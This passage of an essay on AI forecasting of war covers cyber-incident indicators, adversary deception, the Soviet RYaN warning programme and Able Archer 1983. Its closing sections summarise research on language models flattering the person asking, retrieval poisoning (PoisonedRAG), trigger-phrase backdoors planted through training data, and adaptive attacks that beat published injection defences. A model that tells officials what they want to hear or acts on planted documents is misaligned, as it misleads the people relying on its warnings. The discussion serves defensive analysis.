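One reported success seems to contradict this. The Associated Press wrote in 2024 that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for a US government client with 80% certainty four months in advance, which would have been around late October 2021. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite the Associated Press and mention the prediction as one sign of AI's promise, but they call it only "reportedly accurate".

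If the date and figure are right, this was an impressive forecast. The Metaculus community forecast was still 35% in mid-December. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens, and a forecast of 35% scores 0.42.

To judge the system as well as the forecast, someone would need a dated copy, the exact wording of the question and the system's estimates for other crises. The obvious test is the build-up of spring 2021, which didn't lead to an invasion. A system that gave an 80% chance of invasion whenever Russian troops massed would have scored 0.04 in 2022 but 0.64 in spring 2021. Its average of 0.34 would be worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The client may have checked all this privately, but nobody else can check it from a news report of one success.

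Selection bias is a problem here too, because many companies sell geopolitical forecasts, and those that expected no invasion have had little reason to mention it since. The 2025 report's other example, the US military's Raven Sentry, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. That was useful, but forecasting violence in a war already under way is easier than forecasting the start of one.

### Combining cyber and conflict data

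Adding records of cyber attacks could in principle improve a system's forecasts of war. Riedl and Runge matched cyber attacks in EuRepoC with political violence in ACLED by country and date. They found that weeks with more cyber attacks also tended to have more political violence, and that cyber attacks on Ukraine spiked as the full-scale war began in early 2022.

However, they aimed to forecast cyber attacks rather than wars. They recommend, but did not build or test, graph neural networks, which represent countries or groups as points in a network and learn how events at one point affect the others. Their weekly correlation, like Clipea's monthly one, can't show whether the hackers or the soldiers acted first.

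Two earlier studies also used political events to forecast cyber attacks. Okutan, Yang and McConky (2018) improved predictions of attacks on companies by adding news about global conflict. Lakha and colleagues (2023) found that networks of political events drawn from the news could sometimes help predict attacks by states. Neither study compared forecasts of war made with and without cyber data.

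Adding cyber incidents to such a model would probably improve its forecasts only slightly for most countries. Incidents occur on only 0.24% of country-days, so the cyber column is nearly all zeros. Ukraine has had many incidents, but only one full-scale invasion for the model to learn from.

### Where AI could help

In *How artificial intelligence can support peace*, Hegre (2026) expects AI to help with monitoring, risk analysis and working through scenarios. AI could plausibly improve warnings based on cyber attacks in three ways, but the evidence for them is uneven.

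Faster attribution would be valuable because an incident of unknown origin is much weaker evidence than one that analysts can attribute to a rival. If AI had cut a four-week investigation to one week, analysts would have identified the attacker before the fighting in Georgia and Venezuela as well as Ukraine. Riedl and Runge suggest that language models could compare descriptions of incidents and attackers across datasets, which might help link a new attack to a known group, but they have not shown that this works. Even if it did, ministers would still have to decide when to accuse another government.

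Wider coverage is easier to demonstrate. One automated weekly Hybrid War Tracker brief covered events in Poland, Romania, Denmark, the Baltic states and Bulgaria, in more languages than most analysts can read. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider this especially useful for regions that intelligence agencies usually neglect. But the brief contained mistakes, so people still need to check such broad coverage.

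The best evidence for AI forecasting concerns the use of base rates. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 AI entries ranked above superforecasters in preliminary results on dataset questions, which depend heavily on looking up past frequencies. A system that starts from the record of past crises is less likely to treat one alarming hack as proof of war. However, it may give different answers to the same question, as the nuclear-crisis benchmark by Jensen and colleagues showed.

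Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces that inconsistency, but adding more forecasters doesn't always help. In the summer contest that Wilson describes, the ten best bots together nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points per question.

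## Deception and self-deception in warning systems

AI forecasters are scored mostly on questions where nobody has planted false evidence. A government that is planning a war, or wants others to think it is, has good reason to plant false evidence. Governments can also mislead themselves, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s with its RYaN warning programme.

### How an adversary can spoil the indicator

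The simplest deception is to stay quiet, as Hamas apparently did before its assault on Israel. Even large forces can stay hidden for a while, and keeping hackers idle is much easier than hiding an aircraft carrier. *Threat Perception, Scare Tactic, or False Alarm?*, a declassified CIA article by Fischer, describes how American carriers evaded Soviet ocean surveillance in the early 1980s and launched aircraft that simulated attacks on Soviet targets.

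An adversary can also raise false alarms until the other side stops reacting. Egypt repeatedly massed troops for exercises in 1973, and Israel raised its readiness that spring at considerable expense, but no attack came. In October, Israeli intelligence mistook the real build-up for another exercise until the last hours. In the early 1980s, American bombers flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute. They sometimes did this several times a week, then stopped for weeks. Fischer writes that the aim was to keep the Soviets guessing, but such flights could also have made a real attack harder to recognise.

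There seems to be no well-documented case of a state staging cyber attacks to deceive another state's warning system. Russia's years of hacking Ukraine had a similar effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

A third deception is the false flag, in which attackers make an incident look like someone else's work. During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, malware took down the Games' website and wireless network. Parts of the malware resembled software used by North Korean hackers, and some early reports blamed North Korea. The security company Kaspersky then showed that the attackers had forged one of the most convincing clues. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with carrying it out.

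A forecaster who believed the false clues would have raised their estimate of the odds of war in Korea because of a Russian operation. The false flag could spoil a warning by creating just a few weeks of doubt, since most of the lead times in the historical cases were shorter than that.

Finally, an adversary can plant a false report without disrupting the networks. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. American share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, partly because trading software reacted to the report. They then recovered. A warning system that uses the same feeds could raise a false alarm.

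Spies can also pass on misleading material. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret review for the White House, quotes the FBI on American double agents who were passing documents to Soviet-bloc intelligence. Moscow could read some of the documents as evidence that the United States was able and willing to strike first, even if no one intended to send that message.

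### What deception does to the odds

In the running example, a disruptive cyber incident occurs in 90% of run-ups to war and 30% of quiet periods, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose the adversary knows that its opponent watches for such incidents. It holds back its hackers in a share s of the run-ups that would have contained an incident, and stages one in a share f of the quiet periods that would have had none. The ratio becomes:

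likelihood ratio = 0.9 × (1 − s) / (0.3 + 0.7 × f)

The table starts from a 30% chance of war and sets s to one third and f to 30%.

| Adversary's behaviour | Run-ups with an incident | Quiet periods with an incident | Likelihood ratio | Chance of war after an incident | Chance of war after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 56% | 6% |
| Holds back before some wars | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 46% | 20% |
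| Stages incidents in quiet periods | 90% | 51% | 1.8 | 43% | 8% |
| Does both | 60% | 51% | 1.2 | 34% | 26% |

With both kinds of deception, the forecast stays close to 30% whether or not an incident occurs. If a state held back incidents before half of the wars and staged them in about a fifth of the quiet periods that would otherwise have none, the ratio would be exactly 1.

An adversary's deception works best when cyber incidents are equally common whether or not it is about to attack, because then neither an incident nor its absence helps defenders predict military action. The adversary has no reason to make incidents rarer before a war than at other times. If its hackers always fell silent beforehand, anyone who noticed the pattern could treat the silence as a warning.

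The larger danger is that a forecaster doesn't know about the deception and keeps using the old ratio of 3. After 90 quiet days, this forecaster puts the chance of war at 6% when it is really 26%. Past data will not correct the error quickly, because wars between any two states are so rare that the adversary may need to deceive only once.

### Why costly signs hold up better

An invader loses almost nothing by holding back a cyber attack on some websites, and a bluffer can stage one with little effort. By contrast, a government that sends field hospitals to the border as a bluff has to find the staff, vehicles and supplies, and one that invades without them will lose wounded soldiers it could have saved. A bluff that includes blood supplies is even harder to sustain, because donated red cells keep for only about six weeks and would have to be replaced repeatedly over a winter.

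Suppose medical units and blood move forward in 80% of run-ups to war and 10% of other crises, making the move eight times as likely before a war. Suppose also that, because deception has serious drawbacks, the adversary holds them back in only one in ten of the run-ups in which they would otherwise move, and fakes the move in only one in ten of the other crises in which they would otherwise stay put. The ratio falls from 8 to 3.8, but seeing the move still raises a 30% chance of war to 62%. This is why Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine, was right to take its movement of blood supplies seriously.

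Armies also take field hospitals on large exercises, so deploying them isn't conclusive evidence of coming military action. A report that an army is moving blood supplies is as easy to fake as any other report. A sign that takes substantial resources to produce helps analysts only if they can check it directly, for example with satellite photographs, and know how often it occurs in peacetime. The Soviet Union watched Western blood banks for years without knowing what activity was normal in peacetime.

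### The Soviet RYaN programme

RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack") was an attempt by the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, to detect a surprise Western strike in time to respond. Many Soviet leaders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941. They also expected the United States to deploy new Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. In May 1981, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told a conference of his officers that the United States was preparing for war and might strike first.

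Officers in the field received the alarming version, but Andropov was calmer in private. That summer he told Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start" one. Miles quotes the conversation from the Stasi's files in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*.

The programme had two parts, which popular accounts often merge. One was a computer model of the balance of power. According to the advisory board, the KGB put it into use in 1979, and it grew to 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength. About 200 staff kept the data up to date. The model fixed American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB specialists considered 70 comfortable and 60 safe. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it had fallen below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political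 leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

The KGB assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead of the Soviet Union, so a bad year for the Soviet economy could push the score closer to triggering an alarm without any American action. The score did not measure whether anyone in Washington wanted a war. In Grabo's terms, the KGB mistook capability for intent. The advisory board thought the model appealed to the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, because nearly all its members had trained as engineers. But the board could not say how much the score influenced them, and it found no evidence of war plans tied to the score.

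The other part was a list of signs for intelligence officers to look for. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the Stasi's copy, which had 292 indicators by 1986, including unusually full car parks at the White House, officials abruptly leaving dinners, large blood drives, the transfer of important documents to protected archives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Some of these reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared for war.

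The Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators. The surviving files contain no sign that anyone ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would amount to a warning. They also don't show how often a White House car park filled up in an ordinary month. Without that figure, nobody could have calculated a likelihood ratio for a full car park.

### Reports made to order

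In February 1983 the KGB ordered its offices in NATO countries to report on RYaN every two weeks, even when they had nothing new. The officers in London who wrote these reports did not believe an attack was coming, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. They still sent alarming accounts of Western military preparations, because Moscow kept asking for them.

Much of this account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He called the process a vicious circle, in which headquarters demanded reports, became alarmed by them, and demanded more. Officers had to file reports whether or not war was coming, so headquarters could learn only from what the reports contained, and officers were choosing the contents to please headquarters.

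The KGB did worry about errors, and in August 1984 one of its deputy directors, Lev Shapkin, spoke to the Stasi about "the problem of not getting deceived". Yet its warning programme grew, and Schaefer and colleagues found monthly reports up to April 1989. The title of one from September 1987 refers to signs of a sudden nuclear attack, but the report describes the planned elimination of intermediate-range missiles. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, dismissed the output as regular reports that some country was not planning to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

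### How close was war in November 1983?

Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad when NATO held its annual exercise Able Archer from 7 to 11 November 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) begins with the exercise's fictional plot, in which fighting in Yemen, Syria and Iran grows into a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. NATO staff then practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. That year they used new message formats and simulated each step from normal readiness to full alert.

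Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its offices an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) gives the popular version of what followed, in which the superpowers came close to war largely because Moscow relied on a computer program built on false assumptions.

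After more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders' fear of an American attack had been real and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations on a hair trigger. It criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984 that had confidently ruled out such fear. Fischer thinks American observers could not imagine their own country as the aggressor, and notes that the intelligence analysts had not been told about the bomber flights that had partly provoked the Soviet behaviour they were trying to explain.

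Miles makes the strongest case that war was not close, using archives in Berlin, Prague and elsewhere. In early October 1983, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. The Politburo discussed domestic matters when it met on 15 November. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which is hard to explain if anyone thought the exercise was cover for an attack.

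The evidence of alarm is better at lower levels. The National Security Archive (2025) published a 1989 memo by Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise. According to the memo, American eavesdroppers learned that a Soviet air army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots had advised against raising American readiness in response. Two senior CIA officials called the episode worrisome and accepted that another officer might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious risks of escalation.

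There is little evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first, though the KGB's archives remain closed and retired Soviet officials had reasons to deny that they had panicked. Even Benjamin Fischer, who had judged the fear largely genuine (Fischer 1997), later wrote that the documents allowed a more balanced view and that the Soviets were nervous but not "shaking in their boots". The more plausible danger was that two local alerts would intensify each other.

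RYaN probably played a small part in this. Miles describes it as an unfinished research project in 1983, while the advisory board describes a model whose results already went to the Politburo in monthly reports. Both could be right if the power-balance model was running but the system for processing indicators was not. Either way, the documented failure was slower than the popular story suggests. For years the programme collected signs of an attack that nobody was planning, and it had no procedure that could have shown its owners they were wrong.

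### What carries over to AI systems

The question an official asks a language model affects the evidence it returns. If asked to list signs that a country is about to attack, the model will usually find some, because large armies are always moving troops or equipment. Developers train language models partly on users' approval, and the models tend to agree with the person asking, as KGB officers did out of fear for their careers.

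Mistaking repetition for independent confirmation is a bigger problem now than it was for the KGB. Moscow insisted that the Stasi's list of warning signs conform strictly to its own, so when both services reported the same sign, they were applying the same theory of how war begins. Today hundreds of websites can copy a story within minutes, and software may count each copy as a separate report.

Some people are already producing such copies in bulk. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that a pro-Russian network called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims in 33% of NewsGuard's tests. Using different questions, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. Early news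 of a cyber attack in a small country is such a subject, so these lower figures are only partly reassuring for a warning system.

Two experiments show how little false material an attacker may need. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that search a collection of documents before answering, and found that five texts planted among millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents planted in training data could install a hidden fault in models of very different sizes. That fault only made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so it is weak evidence that someone could bias a forecast of war. The first experiment is more relevant because a warning system has to search new documents every day.

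RYaN's inputs came mainly from officers of the KGB and allied services, whom outsiders could mislead only through double agents or staged events. Current AI systems might read web pages that anyone can publish, so in this respect they are more exposed to deception than RYaN was.

AI forecasts are easier to check, however. No event could have proved a score of 45 wrong. If an AI system gives a 12% chance of war within 90 days, a government can measure its accuracy over hundreds of such forecasts and compare it with rival systems. Accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't show that a system can cope with planted evidence, though, and rival systems may all have relied on the same false story.

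### Remedies and how well they work

Independent sources are the remedy with the best historical support. The Stasi had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who reported no preparations for war during Able Archer. Soviet officers also listened to the channels NATO would have used to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order. Neither source depended on counting cars or blood donors. Some of this evidence comes from what participants said decades later, but it fits the calm tone of East German reports from the time.

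How much a second source helps depends on whether it is independent of the first. If an adversary can corrupt any one source 20% of the time, it will corrupt two independent sources together only 4% of the time, but the figure stays at 20% if the second source copies the first.

If the KGB had recorded a probability of attack every month from 1981, comparing those forecasts with events would have exposed RYaN's weakness early. AI forecasters now get this kind of feedback in public tournaments, but it arrives slowly for wars and can't reveal a deception that an adversary is holding back for a critical moment.

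The advisory board also proposed that analysts set out each plausible explanation of the evidence, estimate its probability and state the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, propaganda may have looked like the most likely explanation of the Soviet alarm. But if the Soviets were really afraid, dismissing their fear could have led the United States to hold provocative exercises, so even a small chance that the fear was real justified caution. The proposal is sensible and close to the cost-loss rule, but the board argued from a single episode and offered no evidence that this method produces better estimates.

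Deliberate tests with false data find weaknesses, as *PoisonedRAG* showed, but they are less reliable as proof of safety. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences against inputs designed to manipulate language models. Attackers' success rates against most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A government that tests its warning system once, with a fixed set of fake reports, will therefore learn little about how the system would perform against an opponent who keeps trying.

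Human review has a mixed record. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted this at once. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) warns that an officer who trusted the system might have brought about a nuclear war. Less than four weeks earlier, though, Soviet officers had shot down the Korean airliner. No computer had identified it as a spy plane, but according to the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, the officers were "absolutely convinced" that it was on a spying mission.

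Reviewers also need information that the system lacks. The West Point cadets who resisted wrong AI advice had some skill at the task, but an official who has never studied a country's military can only guess whether an alarm about it makes sense. Perroots chose correctly in November 1983, but the advisory board found that he and his colleagues had acted on instinct because nobody had told them that the Soviets might be afraid.
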